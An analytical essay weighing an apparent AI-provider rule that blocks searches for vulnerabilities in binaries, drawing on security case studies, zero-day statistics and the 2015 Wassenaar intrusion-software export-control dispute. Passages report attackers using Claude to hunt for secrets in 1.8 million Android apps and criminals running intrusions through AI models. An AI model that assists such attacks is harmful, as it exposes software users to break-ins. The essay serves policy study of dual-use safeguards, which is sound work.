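
A rule based on file format treats an engineer and a thief the same when both have the source code. It also treats the engineer differently when she reviews the code than when she checks the binary release built from it. But a rule based on provenance needs evidence from outside the file, since a stolen copy may be identical to the engineer's.

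Decompiler output shows how easily a rule about format can become a rule about origin. A provider could classify the output as source code because it is readable text, or as a binary because it came from one, which makes origin part of the rule. The second choice fits better with the idea that outsiders work from binaries. But it would also cover the hospital's repair work, and the provider would have to explain why origin counts for this kind of text and not for stolen source code.

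The phrase "your own source code", on Anthropic's October help page, combines a condition about provenance ("your own") with one about format ("source code"). If the vendor of a hospital's scheduling program goes out of business, the hospital might decompile the program to keep it running. The hospital has a lawful copy of the program, and its staff now maintain the readable decompiled code, but it is unclear whether that code counts as the hospital's "own source code".

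## How do defenders and attackers actually use source code and binaries?

Anthropic blocks searches for flaws in binaries because it believes they come disproportionately from attackers. Nobody has tested that belief directly by publishing a count of the people who search source code and binaries for flaws, sorted by purpose. But there is public evidence on how security professionals work, which products intruders exploit and how intrusions begin, and it includes both defenders and attackers using source code and binaries.

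| | Source code | Binaries |
|---|---|---|
| Defenders | Searches of Firefox and other open-source projects; DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge | Malware analysis; firmware reviews; bug bounties on closed products; the discovery of the XZ Utils backdoor; DARPA's Cyber Grand Challenge |
| Attackers | Theft of vendors' source code; the planting of the XZ Utils backdoor; attacks on PHP (probably) | Malicious images for Samsung phones (probably); a hunt for secrets in Android apps |

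"Probably" marks cases in which investigators know what the attackers targeted but not what material they studied. A table of cases can't test a claim about proportions, but it helps identify which legitimate work a rule on binaries affects and which attacks it doesn't.

### Defenders who have only the binary

Malware analysts work mostly on binaries, but this is weak evidence against Anthropic's rule on searching binaries for vulnerabilities, because the policy is meant to allow malware analysis. The work of defenders who search binaries for vulnerabilities is better evidence because the rule blocks it.

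In *An Observational Investigation of Reverse Engineers' Processes* (2019), Votipka, Rabin and colleagues watched 16 experienced reverse engineers retrace a recent piece of work. Eleven mainly looked for vulnerabilities, four analyzed malware and one did both. The vulnerability finders demonstrated their methods on three applications, three pieces of system software, two pieces of device firmware and three practice programs. Those who chose practice programs did so because their normal work was proprietary or confidential.

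The researchers recruited partly through companies that run bug bounties, in which vendors pay outsiders to report flaws. When a vendor of closed software offers a bounty, it invites outsiders to search a program without access to its source code. Microsoft reported paying 344 researchers a total of $17 million in the year to June 2025. Some of that money was for flaws in online services, where the researchers had neither the source code nor the binary, so the total covers more than work on binaries.

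In *A Task Analysis of Static Binary Reverse Engineering for Security*, Nyre-Yu, Butler and Bolstad studied almost exactly the task that Anthropic blocks. They asked experienced analysts to find a vulnerability in a small binary without running it. The vulnerability could have let someone gain full control of a machine without authorization. A classifier given only this request might well flag it as preparation for a break-in, but the researchers describe people who do this work as "cyber defenders".

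Anthropic treats some binary testing as defence. Its *Project Glasswing* gave selected organizations a powerful model to help secure important software. In the announcement, Anthropic listed "black box testing of binaries", which means testing programs without knowing their internal workings, among the tasks it expected partners to do. This is consistent with the rule for general users, because Anthropic chose the partners.

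Defenders also examine compiled software whose source code is public, because the binary may not match the source. In March 2024, Microsoft engineer Andres Freund noticed that remote logins to a test computer took about half a second longer than they should. He traced the delay to XZ Utils, a widely used open-source compression tool, and discovered a backdoor, hidden code that would let an outsider into affected machines.

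The XZ project's public repository contained part of the malicious code, disguised as test data. But the script that activated it appeared only in the packaged releases that Linux distributors download. A reviewer who read every line of ordinary source code in the repository could therefore have missed the backdoor. Freund found it by investigating how the installed software behaved.

One way to check shipped software is a reproducible build, in which several people compile the same source code independently and see whether they get identical binaries. This alone wouldn't have caught the XZ Utils backdoor if distributors had all started from the tampered package, because their binaries would have matched. They also needed to compare the package with the repository. An engineer who wants an AI model's help checking the compiled code has to show it a binary and ask whether anything in it gives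 outsiders access, a request that closely resembles a search for vulnerabilities.

### DARPA's two contests

DARPA, the US military's research agency, has held two contests to automate cyber defence, each using different material. In the final of its Cyber Grand Challenge in August 2016, seven machines received compiled programs without the source code. Each machine had to find flaws, repair its own copies without breaking them, and prove it could exploit the copies its rivals were running. Mayhem, built by the company ForAllSecure, won. It then entered a contest against human teams and finished last, even though the organizers had simplified the programs to suit it.

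The later AI Cyber Challenge, which ended in August 2025, gave its finalists the source code of widely used open-source projects written in C and Java. The organizers had planted flaws in the code. The finalists' systems found 54 of them and repaired 43. They also found 18 flaws that were already in the projects.

The first contest is evidence that defenders can work on binaries, and even repair a program without its source. It also shows how closely attack and defence are linked, because each machine used the same analysis to protect itself and to score against its rivals. The move to source code made sense for a contest meant to help open-source maintainers, who need to read a patch before accepting it. But the organizers chose the material based on what they wanted to encourage, so their choice can't establish how often working defenders use source code or binaries.

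### Defenders who have the source code

Defenders have already used AI models to find many serious vulnerabilities in source code. *Partnering with Mozilla to improve Firefox's security* (Ben Asher, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) reports that Claude Opus 4.6 found 22 vulnerabilities in Firefox in two weeks. Mozilla rated 14 of them as high severity, a number equal to almost a fifth of the high-severity flaws it fixed in Firefox in all of 2025.

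Anthropic has since searched many more projects. *An opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that six months of scanning turned up more than 29,000 candidate vulnerabilities, of which the company's reviewers had checked only about 6,000. Anthropic therefore launched a free service that sends a model's findings straight to maintainers who ask for them, without anyone at Anthropic reviewing them first. The service is for established projects that can already keep up with verified reports of serious flaws, according to Anthropic's *OSS Scanner* page.

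A service like this is useful only if most of its reports are correct. Pogorelec (2026), in *Anthropic offers free AI security scans to open-source maintainers*, describes a check of 97 findings that an early version had rated high or critical, drawn from 48 projects. Penetration testers judged them as follows:

| Result | Findings | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Met Anthropic's criteria for disclosure | 85 | 88% |
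| Genuine, but duplicated a known issue or another finding | 11 | 11% |
| Invalid | 1 | 1% |

Anton Arapov of the OpenSSL Corporation, which supports widely used encryption software, told Pogorelec that AI vulnerability reports had been "appalling" about 18 months earlier. He now considers Anthropic's reports as good as human ones and sometimes better, particularly when they include a working exploit, because an engineer can then verify the flaw immediately.

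The check covered only findings that the scanner rated serious. Anthropic also acknowledges that reports may overstate severity or be wrong about what a project is supposed to protect against. Still, the results are good evidence that searching source code can help defenders at scale, which is the main reason for allowing it. They don't measure how much defenders would gain from similar searches of closed products, where an outsider who finds a flaw in the binary must wait for the vendor to fix it.

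The backlog of unchecked findings also gives attackers an opportunity, because an attacker with a comparable model could find many of the same flaws before the maintainers hear about them.

### Attackers who have the source code

PHP, a programming language that runs a large share of websites, is open source. In October 2026 its developers released emergency fixes for two critical flaws that let an outsider run code on a server without logging in. According to InfoQ's *PHP Patches Two Critical RCE Flaws That Were Already Under Attack* (2026), Amazon recorded an attempt to exploit them four days before the fixes. Arghire (2026), in *PHP2Shell Patches Land as First Exploitation Attempts Hit Sensors*, also reported attempts seen by several security companies before the release.

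*PHP2Shell* (Constantin, 2026) reports OpenAI's claim that frontier AI found the flaws before attackers did. The early attempts are compatible with this claim, because attackers may have found the flaws separately a little later or heard about them while PHP's developers were preparing the fixes. The news reports don't show which happened, or whether the attackers had studied PHP's source at all.

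A public fix for open-source software can help attackers too, because it shows where the flaw is while many servers still run the old version. In 2017, intruders broke into the credit bureau Equifax through a flaw in Apache Struts, an open-source tool for building web applications, about two months after its developers published a fix. By then other people had published exploits for the flaw, so the intruders may have attacked open-source software without ever reading its source code.

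Defenders also seem to be getting less time to install fixes. *Look What You Made Us Patch* (Charrier, Sadowski and colleagues, 2026), Google's review of flaws that attackers exploited in 2025, reports that the gap between a vulnerability's disclosure and its widespread exploitation by multiple groups is shrinking.

Attackers sometimes steal the source code of closed products. Charrier and colleagues describe a 2025 espionage campaign that targeted technology companies' intellectual property, potentially including source code, and they attribute it to operators linked to China. They warn that the attackers could use stolen code to find new flaws and threaten the companies' customers. In October 2025, F5, which makes networking products, disclosed that a state-backed intruder had taken some of the source code for its BIG-IP product line, along with information about flaws F5 was still working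 on.

The XZ Utils attacker, using the name Jia Tan, contributed to the project for more than two years, became one of its maintainers and then used that position to publish the tampered releases. This person had as good a claim as anyone to be working on their "own source code", the condition on Anthropic's October help page. A check of the user's role in the project would also have wrongly cleared them.

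### Attackers who have only the binary

Between July 2024 and February 2025, people uploaded several suspicious images to VirusTotal, a service that checks files for malware. Charrier and colleagues found that the images exploited a flaw in Quram, a library that reads pictures on Samsung phones. A successful attack would give the attacker access to all the photos and videos in the phone's media store. Samsung keeps the library's source code private, so whoever found the flaw probably worked from the compiled version.

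Defenders were examining the same library. Project Zero, a Google team that looks for unknown flaws, has a public list of vulnerabilities it has reported to vendors, including several others in that library. If a member of the team and a spyware developer had each asked Opus 5 under general access to find flaws in the compiled library, the policy would have blocked both requests.

A second case in Google's review is an exploit for a SonicWall remote-access appliance, which Google's analysts collected in late 2025. The exploit combined several flaws, one of which SonicWall had fixed in March 2024 without publicly disclosing it as a vulnerability. The exploit's makers may have known about that flaw before the fix, or they may have worked it out from the update. Another flaw was in a service written in Python, which often ships as readable source code. The attack may therefore have involved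 source code as well as binaries, even though the product is closed.

Attackers also search finished programs for things other than coding mistakes. *Hackers Used Claude to Hunt for Secrets in 1.8 Million Android Apps* (Paganini, 2026) reports one such case. Such secrets are usually passwords or access keys that developers have left inside a program. Looking for them is not obviously a search for vulnerabilities, so it is unclear whether the binary rule would cover it. The number of apps is also a better clue to who is searching than their format, because a company checking its own products would have only a handful to examine.

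These cases somewhat support Anthropic's belief, because attackers do target closed software and usually lack its source code. Most outside defenders also lack the source code.

### How professionals analyze a program

A provider might still be able to tell attackers from defenders if the two groups asked for different kinds of help with a binary. But researchers who have studied how security professionals work mostly find one general method that serves several purposes.

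Before observing reverse engineers, Votipka and colleagues interviewed ten software testers and 15 white-hat hackers, who search other people's software for flaws in order to get them fixed. Their study, *Hackers vs. Testers* (2018), found that both groups followed similar steps. The researchers attributed the differences in what the groups found largely to experience and knowledge of security, and they identified reverse engineering as an important part of the process.

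For the later study, the team interviewed each of the 16 reverse engineers for about 70 minutes, between October 2018 and January 2019. Participants shared their screens, opened the tools they had used and repeated their original steps while explaining their choices. The work they were retracing had taken anywhere from several hours to weeks. The researchers found three phases:

1. The analyst gets an overview of the program, often by listing the text it contains and the system functions it uses.
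2. The analyst scans the parts that look most relevant and forms ideas about what they do.
3. The analyst tests those ideas, usually by running the program under controlled conditions, and returns to the second phase with the results.

Developers who maintain a program seldom need an overview of it, because they usually know which part they want to change and can consult documentation or colleagues. Reverse engineers generally have neither. So a reverse engineer's first questions about a program mostly reflect a lack of information, which a hospital technician and an intruder would share.

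The researchers were somewhat surprised to find that malware analysts and vulnerability finders used the same general process. They differed mainly in what they examined. Vulnerability finders focused on how a program manages memory, for instance, and malware analysts on its network connections. The shared process makes it harder for a classifier to allow malware analysis while blocking vulnerability searches.

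Participants also combined binaries with source code. Five of the 16 searched for public versions of code they believed a program contained. One malware analyst thought he recognized a well-known encryption method, so he downloaded an open-source version and compared its structure and results with the malware's. If he had used an AI model, he would have asked it about both source code and a binary during one job.

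Even someone watching the work may not be able to tell its purpose. One participant investigated how a commercial program checked whether a user had paid for the full version. A security reviewer might want to know whether that check is sound, and a software pirate would be interested in the same code.

Votipka and colleagues note that reverse engineers often aim to find and exploit flaws, whereas other programmers reading unfamiliar code are usually fixing errors or adding features. This supports Anthropic's comparison between source code and binaries, since almost all ordinary development happens in source code. But the comparison changes if it covers only people already looking for vulnerabilities, because that group excludes ordinary development.

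Several newer studies add participants or describe different work. *RE-mind* (2022) compared the strategies of 39 novices and 33 experts by recording them as they analyzed two unfamiliar binaries without running them. The recordings total 16,325 minutes, or nearly four hours per person. *Decomperson* (2022) lists vulnerability analysis, malware detection and firmware re-hosting (running a device's firmware on another machine, often to test it) among the security tasks that require people to reverse engineer binaries. *Understanding Hackers’ Work* (2023) looked more broadly at how twelve security professionals carry out assignments, how they think and what gets in their way.

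These studies show that many professionals analyze binaries for legitimate reasons, and describe the work in some detail. But their participants were volunteers. Votipka and colleagues recruited theirs from online forums, conferences, bug-bounty companies and hacking-contest teams, and accepted only people with at least three years' experience. Criminals are unlikely to volunteer or share their screens, so the samples can't show what proportion of reverse engineers are attackers. Votipka and colleagues also warn that a qualitative study can't establish how common any practice is.

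### Which products intruders exploit

Records of real attacks don't rely on volunteers. If intruders mostly exploited closed-source products, that would be some evidence that they mostly worked from binaries. The best-known annual count is Google's, which covers zero-days (vulnerabilities that attackers exploit before a patch is publicly available).

Charrier and colleagues counted 90 zero-days in 2025, up from 78 in 2024 but below the record of 100 in 2023. Products made for businesses accounted for 43 of the 90, the highest number and share so far, and about half of those 43 were in security and networking products. State-sponsored espionage groups concentrated on security and networking products, which are often closed appliances, so their attacks fit Anthropic's account better than most attacks do.

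The review doesn't separate flaws in open products from those in closed ones, and counts by vendor are only a rough substitute. SecurityWeek's *Google*, an article on the same data, lists 25 zero-days in Microsoft products, 11 in Google's, eight in Apple's and four in Cisco's. Microsoft and Cisco, which sell mainly closed products, account for 29 of the 90, or about a third. But much of the code in Google's Chrome and Android is open source, and Apple publishes the source of some important components. These counts also leave out the other 42 zero-days.

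A single product can have exploitable flaws in both its open-source and closed components. Google's review describes five flaws that let attackers escape a browser's sandbox, the barrier that keeps a malicious web page away from the rest of the device. Three were in components whose source is public, including the system that runs Android apps. One was in a closed graphics library from Qualcomm. The fifth attack targeted another closed graphics library, but Google fixed the flaw by adding a missing check to open-source browser code. Attackers combined that flaw with others in Chrome and the Linux kernel, whose source code is also public.

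The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) also keeps a list of exploited flaws, the Known Exploited Vulnerabilities catalogue. It adds a vulnerability when it has reliable evidence that attackers have used it. The list is broader than Google's because it includes flaws that attackers first exploited after a patch came out. Each entry names the vendor and product but doesn't record whether the source code is public. Someone would have to classify the entries one by one, and would run into the same difficulty with products that contain both kinds of code.

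Even a perfect split between open and closed products wouldn't show whether attackers worked from source code or binaries. A person can find a flaw in an open-source program by testing the compiled version, and intruders may have the source of a closed one, as F5's experience shows. Many attackers buy or copy their exploits without studying either form. These lists also include only detected attacks. Google suspects, for example, that its count of 14 zero-days in routers and other devices at the edge of a network is too low, because most such devices can't run software that detects break-ins.

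Most importantly, the lists count exploited flaws, while Anthropic's claim is about searches for flaws. If 50 attackers and 500 defenders searched the same closed product, and one attacker found and exploited a flaw, Google's count would include that flaw but none of the 500 defensive searches.

### Intrusions that need neither form

Many intruders don't need a software flaw to get in. Mandiant, a Google-owned company that investigates break-ins, publishes yearly figures on how those break-ins began. Its *M-Trends 2026* (2026) draws on more than 500,000 hours of investigations in 2025. The table combines Mandiant's leading figure with others that SecurityWeek reported.

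| How the intrusion began | Share |
|---|---|
| Exploit | 32% |
| Voice phishing (deceiving someone by phone) | 11% |
| An earlier compromise | 10% |
| Stolen credentials | 9% |
| Email phishing | 6% |

Exploits were the most common way in for the sixth year in a row. But stolen credentials and the two kinds of phishing account for 26% of cases, where the intruder could get in without looking at source code or a binary. The figure would be higher if some of the earlier compromises also began with a password or a deceptive phone call.

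The 32% is also an upper limit on the share of intrusions in this sample that began with the intruder finding a new flaw. Someone else may have found the flaw, possibly years earlier. Blocking searches for new flaws does not stop an intruder who uses a publicly known one.

Mandiant's share for voice phishing covers only investigations in which it could identify how the intruder got in, according to Help Net Security's *Attackers are handing off access in 22 seconds, Mandiant finds*. Mandiant's figures also come only from organizations that hired outside help, so they would not include a small clinic that reset a stolen password on its own.

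### What AI companies can see

An AI company can examine what people asked its models to do, which gives it evidence that no outside researcher has. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) covers malicious activity that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. Those responsible included suspected state-sponsored groups, financially motivated criminals and commercial spyware vendors.

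Anthropic agrees with the many commentators who focus on the danger of AI developing exploits at scale, but it considers the risk more pronounced across an attack as a whole, where AI lets intruders work faster, against more targets and with fewer resources. This fits Mandiant's data, since an intruder who enters with a stolen password still has to find and take valuable files. It also suggests that a rule about searching binaries addresses a fairly small part of what attackers want from a model.

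The cases can't show how large that part is. Anthropic says it chose the most notable and novel activity, not typical misuse. It also chose from operations it had detected, and an attacker who asks a few careful questions about a binary is harder to detect than one who runs an entire break-in through Claude. The cases also don't cover the legitimate users who submitted similar material, and Anthropic's comparison depends on them too.

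Most of the period came before July 2026, when Anthropic began treating source code and binaries differently. The company may therefore have records it could use to test its belief. It could compare how often the accounts it banned for attacks had submitted binaries with how often other security users had. The result would still be uncertain, because a conversation about a compiled program often ends once the model has explained the flaw, and Anthropic may not see whether the user then reports the flaw to the vendor or uses it in an attack.

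## How did export controls define intrusion software, and why did researchers object?

Governments faced a similar problem in 2013, when they tried to restrict sales of spyware without hindering the people who find and fix software flaws. They defined spyware by its technical features, regardless of who would use it or why. Security researchers objected that this definition also covered many of their own tools. The dispute grew in 2015, when the United States proposed to write the definition into law.

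### The sales behind the controls

The Wassenaar Arrangement is a group of states that coordinate their export controls on weapons and on goods with both civilian and military uses. In 2015 it had 41 members, including the United States, Russia and most of the European Union. The members decide by consensus which items to list for control, and each government then writes the lists into its own law. A company generally needs a licence from its government to export a listed item.

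Spyware became a concern after the Arab uprisings of 2011. Archives from the fallen governments showed that Western companies had supplied them with surveillance technology, according to *Comments to the U.S. Department of Commerce on Implementation of 2013 Wassenaar* (2015), a joint filing by the computer scientist Collin Anderson, the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), Human Rights Watch and three other groups. In 2012, France opened a judicial inquiry into Amesys, which two human rights groups accused of selling surveillance systems to the Gaddafi government in Libya.

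In December 2013, the Arrangement's members adopted new controls proposed by the French and British governments. The controls covered systems that monitor traffic across whole networks, as well as items connected with intrusion software, which works on individual devices. The campaign group Privacy International cautiously welcomed both additions in a statement published by IFEX, a network of free-expression groups. Researchers objected mainly to the entries on intrusion software.

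### The definition, clause by clause

The definition appears in the Wassenaar Arrangement's *List of Dual-Use Goods and Technologies and Munitions List* (2015). Software counts as intrusion software if it meets at least one condition on each line:

```
(avoids monitoring tools  OR  defeats protective countermeasures)
                          AND
(takes or changes data    OR  makes a program run outside instructions)
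```

Monitoring tools include antivirus products, firewalls and systems that detect break-ins. Protective countermeasures are techniques that help a device run code safely, such as a browser's sandbox. Intrusion software must be "specially designed or modified" to get past one or the other, so a program doesn't qualify just because an antivirus product misses it.

The second line concerns what the software does on the device. Taking data could mean copying messages from a phone, and changing data could mean altering its settings. The last condition covers software that changes a program's "standard execution path" so that the program runs instructions from outside. For example, a billing program would normally read a customer's last name, store it and print the invoice, but an exploit could make it run an intruder's instructions instead.

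The definition doesn't mention whether the device's owner has given permission. A tester hired by a hospital to break into its systems may use the same software as a spy, and the software meets the definition in both cases. The definition also doesn't distinguish between source code and binaries.

The members exempted several kinds of product, including software that enforces digital copyright restrictions and software that manufacturers, administrators or users install to track or recover their own equipment. They also exempted reverse-engineering tools and debuggers, which let a programmer pause a running program and inspect it. The exemption protected the tools that analysts use to study binaries, whereas Anthropic's rule for Opus 5 blocks general users from searching binaries for flaws.

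### What the members controlled

The members defined intrusion software but did not control it directly. They controlled the things that people use to make it, deliver it and run it. The Wassenaar Arrangement's *Summary of Changes* (2013) lists three new entries:

| Entry | What it covers | Possible example |
|---|---|---|
| 4.A.5 | Systems, equipment and components for generating, operating, delivering or communicating with intrusion software | A server that a police force buys to control spyware on phones |
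| 4.D.4 | Software for the same purposes | A program that builds spyware for a chosen model of phone |
| 4.E.1.c | Technology for developing intrusion software | Unpublished instructions for making an exploit reliable |

A later US notice, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Information Security Controls* (2021), describes the controlled hardware and software as "command and delivery platforms". The third entry is potentially very broad, because in export law "technology" means technical information or assistance, and "development" covers every stage before mass production, including design research and prototype testing.

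Members of the Wassenaar Arrangement did not control intrusion software itself because, according to a slide presentation by the Arrangement, each instance is different and any infected device could become an export violation. A traveller who unknowingly carried an infected phone across a border might have needed a licence. Leaving out the software also protected researchers who exchange malware samples. However, its definition was separate from the list of controlled items, and a 2015 paper for Access Now, a digital rights group, reported that this was partly why people understood the controls poorly.

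It also weakened the exemption for debuggers. The exemption keeps a debugger from counting as intrusion software, but a debugger could still be controlled as software for generating intrusion software. Anderson and the five groups gave the example of Immunity Debugger, whose maker advertised it as a way to write exploits and analyze malware.

Two exemptions apply across the list. One covers software and technology "in the public domain", meaning anyone may pass them on without restriction. The other covers software that a company sells at retail without restriction and customers can install without much help. Basic scientific research is also exempt.

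### Four cases under the 2013 text

| Case | Is intrusion software involved? | Does the exporter need a licence? |
|---|---|---|
| A bug report with a demonstration | Only if the demonstration gets past protections | Not for the demonstration, but possibly for the explanation |
| A penetration-testing product | Yes, if it produces or delivers such exploits | Yes, unless the product is public or sold at retail |
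| An automatic updater | Normally not | Normally not |
| Commercial spyware | Yes, on the target's device | Yes, for the system that delivers and controls it |

A researcher might report a flaw by showing that a very long last name crashes a billing program. This demonstration isn't intrusion software, because it doesn't avoid monitoring or defeat any protection. If she instead uses the flaw to get past the computer's protections and open its calculator, a common harmless proof, the demonstration meets the definition. She may still send the demonstration abroad freely, but her explanation of how she built it could count as technology for developing intrusion software.

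A researcher could avoid the control by publishing her explanation of a flaw. Sending it privately to a foreign vendor might require a licence, even though a private report is safer because it gives the vendor time to fix the flaw before attackers learn about it.

A penetration-testing product that builds and delivers exploits falls under entry 4.D.4. The free version of Metasploit, a widely used testing tool, is exempt because it is public. A commercial product might qualify for the retail exemption, but only if its maker sells it without restriction. Anderson and the five groups warned that a company could lose this exemption by selling only to security professionals. The rule could therefore penalize a company for trying to keep its product away from criminals.

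An automatic updater changes programs on a device and brings in instructions from outside, so it could meet the second half of the definition. It normally doesn't meet the first half, because the device's protections allow it. A tool that patches a program while it is running is harder to classify if it has to get around one of those protections.

Commercial spyware usually has one part that runs on the target's phone and another that the customer uses to install it and receive the stolen data. The 2013 entries cover the customer's part and any software that produces the spyware, such as a console sold by the Italian company Hacking Team. Vendors of such systems sell to a few government customers and support them after the sale, so the retail exemption is unlikely to apply.

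### The US proposal

The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) handles export licences for most dual-use goods in the United States. On 20 May 2015 it published *Wassenaar Arrangement 2013 Plenary Agreements Implementation*, its plan for adopting the new controls. Exporters would need a licence for every destination except Canada, unless they were exporting to the US government or on its behalf.

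The notice made the effect on security work much clearer than the Wassenaar text had. BIS listed penetration-testing products among the controlled items. It also interpreted technology for developing intrusion software to include "proprietary research on the vulnerabilities and exploitation of computers". A company's unpublished study of how to break into its own product would seem to fit that description.

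BIS also proposed to withhold the retail exemption, saying this matched its existing treatment of encryption software. Anderson and the five groups replied that the change went beyond the intent of the Wassenaar Arrangement and what other members had done. They argued that it would burden American companies without further protecting human rights, since many of the companies the controls targeted were outside the United States.

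Under the strictest part of the proposal, BIS would by default refuse a licence for anything with "rootkit or zero-day exploit capabilities". A rootkit is software that hides an intruder's presence on a device. Applicants would have to explain what prevented their product from having such capabilities or state that it had them, and BIS could ask for the relevant source code.

The notice defined neither term. Anderson and the five groups pointed out that some specialists call any undisclosed vulnerability a zero-day, while others use the term for any unpatched vulnerability. Testers often find flaws that fit both meanings. Many testing products also let users add modules for newly discovered flaws, so their makers may be unable to rule out support for zero-days.

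Under the proposal, BIS would consider the buyer only after an exporter had applied for a licence. It would look favourably on exports to American companies' subsidiaries in most countries, to certain foreign business partners, and to the governments of Australia, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom. It would judge other applications case by case and consider the exports' effect on human rights. A hospital's security contractor and a spyware vendor would both have to apply, even if BIS then treated them very differently.

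BIS acknowledged that it did not know what effect the rule would have. It invited comments until 20 July and asked specifically whether the rule would harm legitimate vulnerability research.

### Techniques that defenders also use

Some researchers objected long before the US proposal. In July 2014, Sergey Bratus, a computer scientist at Dartmouth College, and two co-authors circulated a critique of the Wassenaar definition. Bratus, Capelis and colleagues (2014) followed with a fuller version that October, *Why Wassenaar Arrangement’s Definitions of Intrusion Software and Controlled Items Put Security*.

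The researchers' main objection was that changing a program's standard execution path is an ordinary software engineering technique. Developers use Detours, a Microsoft library that intercepts and changes what a program does, to fix security flaws, monitor software and look for bugs. BlackICE, an early personal firewall for Windows, installed itself by changing how the operating system ran. The researchers argued that the definition confused a technique with "just one of its potential uses".

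This criticism is strong against the second half of the definition but less conclusive against the whole, because software must also be specially designed to avoid monitoring or defeat protections. A tool that works with the operating system's permission may not meet that condition. Still, security products often have to work in protected parts of a device, and a developer could find it hard to tell whether a technique "defeats" a protection or merely works around it.

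Bratus and colleagues also objected to controls on software that generates intrusion software. Researchers were developing programs that automatically find flaws and build exploits for them. A vendor with hundreds of suspected flaws could use such a program to learn which ones an attacker could exploit, and fix those first. The 2013 text could control the program even though it did not control the individual exploits the program produced. Bratus and colleagues thought this would favour attackers, because defenders have to check software on a large scale and so depend on automation.

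In his comment on the US proposal, Bratus (2015) gave further examples of defensive tools that the wording would cover. One was the malware sandbox, a closed environment in which analysts run a captured program and watch what it does. Analysts design sandboxes to communicate with malware, and "communication with" intrusion software was one of the controlled functions. Another was a Cisco tool that used a flaw in the TeslaCrypt ransomware to help victims recover their files. In his reading, the tool itself was intrusion software, so a program for delivering it to victims would need a licence.

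BIS had written that it knew of no defensive products besides penetration-testing tools that the rule would cover. Bratus's examples are a good rebuttal because they follow closely from the rule's text. They don't show that BIS would have refused licences, but an antivirus company would first have had to work out whether it needed a licence.

In a 2014 paper, Bratus and colleagues proposed controlling "exfiltration software" instead. They reasoned that a government can't spy on a phone remotely unless the phone sends it data. Their definition covered software that transmits data it did not create, unless the data's creator or the system's user or administrator had given informed permission. The control would cover spyware that secretly sent a patient's messages to the police, but not a hospital's backup program, because the hospital had approved it.

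This proposal added permission to the definition, which makes it much better at separating spyware from security tools. However, it might not cover a company that sells only exploits, since an exploit can give access to a phone without sending any data itself. It also depends on facts about consent that are not in the code, so an official couldn't always apply it by examining the software alone.

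After the comment period had ended, Bratus (2015) argued in *The Wassenaar Arrangement's intent fallacy* that judging a technology by its features alone fails for software. He acknowledged that the approach is appealing because it avoids the difficulty of judging intent. A rule that judges a request by whether it contains a binary has the same appeal.

### Reports that cross borders

Google objected to the rule's effect on the everyday work of fixing flaws. In a post on 20 July, the last day for comments, Google lawyer Neil Martin and Tim Willis of the Chrome security team wrote that the company might need thousands of licences, perhaps even tens of thousands (Martin and Willis, 2015). Because Google has engineers in many countries, the rule could cover emails, code reviews, bug-tracking systems and some in-person conversations.

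BIS estimated that each application would take 58 minutes to submit, so 10,000 would take nearly 9,700 hours, or about five people's full-time work for a year. Google could handle that workload. Delay would be a more serious problem, since a flaw would remain unfixed while an engineer in one country waited for permission to explain it to a colleague in another.

An American employer could face the same problem without sending anything abroad. Under US law, sharing controlled technology with a foreign national inside the country can count as an export. Bratus supervised many foreign graduate students and worked with companies under confidentiality agreements. He could not use the exemption for published research for this work, because the companies gave him access to their devices only if he kept the details private. His research on electrical "smart grid" equipment, for example, would have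 been impossible without such an agreement.

Google proposed a permanent exception for anyone who reports a flaw to a manufacturer so it can be fixed. It also wanted companies to be able to share information with their own engineers anywhere in the world. Martin and Willis noted that Google, even with a team of lawyers, wanted a simple flowchart showing when it needed a licence.

Independent researchers had fewer resources. In *On Wassenaar*, the researcher scriptjunkie (2015) feared that regulators would use the broad wording to "arbitrarily fine and prosecute" people in security or software development. He gave no evidence that officials intended this, but a researcher who can't afford a lawyer may reasonably drop a project if its legality depends on undefined terms. Katie Moussouris, then chief policy officer at HackerOne, which runs bug bounties for other companies, argued publicly that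 the rule would hinder vulnerability reporting. She later helped renegotiate the Wassenaar text.

Most of the harm these critics described was predicted, because the United States had not yet adopted its rule. But Japan had adopted the Wassenaar controls, and in September 2015 HP withdrew from running Mobile Pwn2Own, a Tokyo contest where researchers win prizes for demonstrating new exploits on phones. HP blamed the complexity of obtaining import and export licences in time.

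The contest helped defenders because HP passed the winning exploits to the companies whose products they affected. HP's withdrawal is therefore good evidence that the controls could discourage useful work even without the stricter terms of the US proposal. It doesn't show how much research the controls prevented overall, and HP's lawyers may have been more cautious than Japanese officials would have required.

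### The drafters' replies

BIS answered some of the early criticism in an FAQ, which Bratus quotes in his comment. BIS repeated that the rule would not control exploits or other malware. Researchers could send samples and proof-of-concept demonstrations abroad without a licence.

BIS also listed several kinds of information that would remain free of control:

- how to search for a vulnerability
- what causes a vulnerability
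- how to test it, including by trying many different inputs
- how to analyze a program, including by decompiling it.

The rule would cover information needed to build an exploit that could "reliably and predictably defeat protective countermeasures and extract information". BIS would control only the unpublished parts specifically responsible for that result. Under this reading, an analyst could decompile a hospital's scheduling software and tell its foreign vendor about a missing length check without a licence, but she might need one to explain how to exploit the flaw reliably on a fully protected computer.

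Bratus replied that vendors most need the information BIS wanted to control. A flaw that existing protections block is a low priority. To persuade a vendor that a flaw is urgent, a researcher often has to show that an attacker could exploit it despite those protections. The BIS distinction works reasonably well for separating finding a flaw from building a dependable exploit, but it does not separate attack from defence.

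Google also believed that the rule could sometimes cover information about a vulnerability and its causes, despite the assurance that such information would not be controlled. Bratus saw a conflict between that assurance and the presumption against zero-day capabilities, because a detailed account of an unknown flaw can enable a reader to exploit it. BIS expected to reduce the burden by issuing broad licences, but exporters would still have depended on its discretion.

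Privacy International, which had supported the controls, took a position between BIS and its critics. Its *US Publishes Proposed Rules Implementing 2013 Wassenaar Agreements* reported assurances that the controls were not intended to restrict exploit research or sales, but found that the proposal lacked strong and clear protections for research. In a submission to the Commerce Department, it asked the department to require licenses only for carefully chosen and well-defined surveillance technologies, with explicit exceptions for research.

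### The case for looking at the buyer

In early July 2015, about two weeks before the comment deadline, someone leaked a large set of Hacking Team's internal documents. According to Anderson and the five groups, the company's clients included Azerbaijan, Bahrain, Ethiopia, Saudi Arabia and Sudan. The leak strengthened the case for controlling spyware. It also showed the value of open information about exploits, because software companies used the leaked material to fix flaws that Hacking Team's customers could have exploited.

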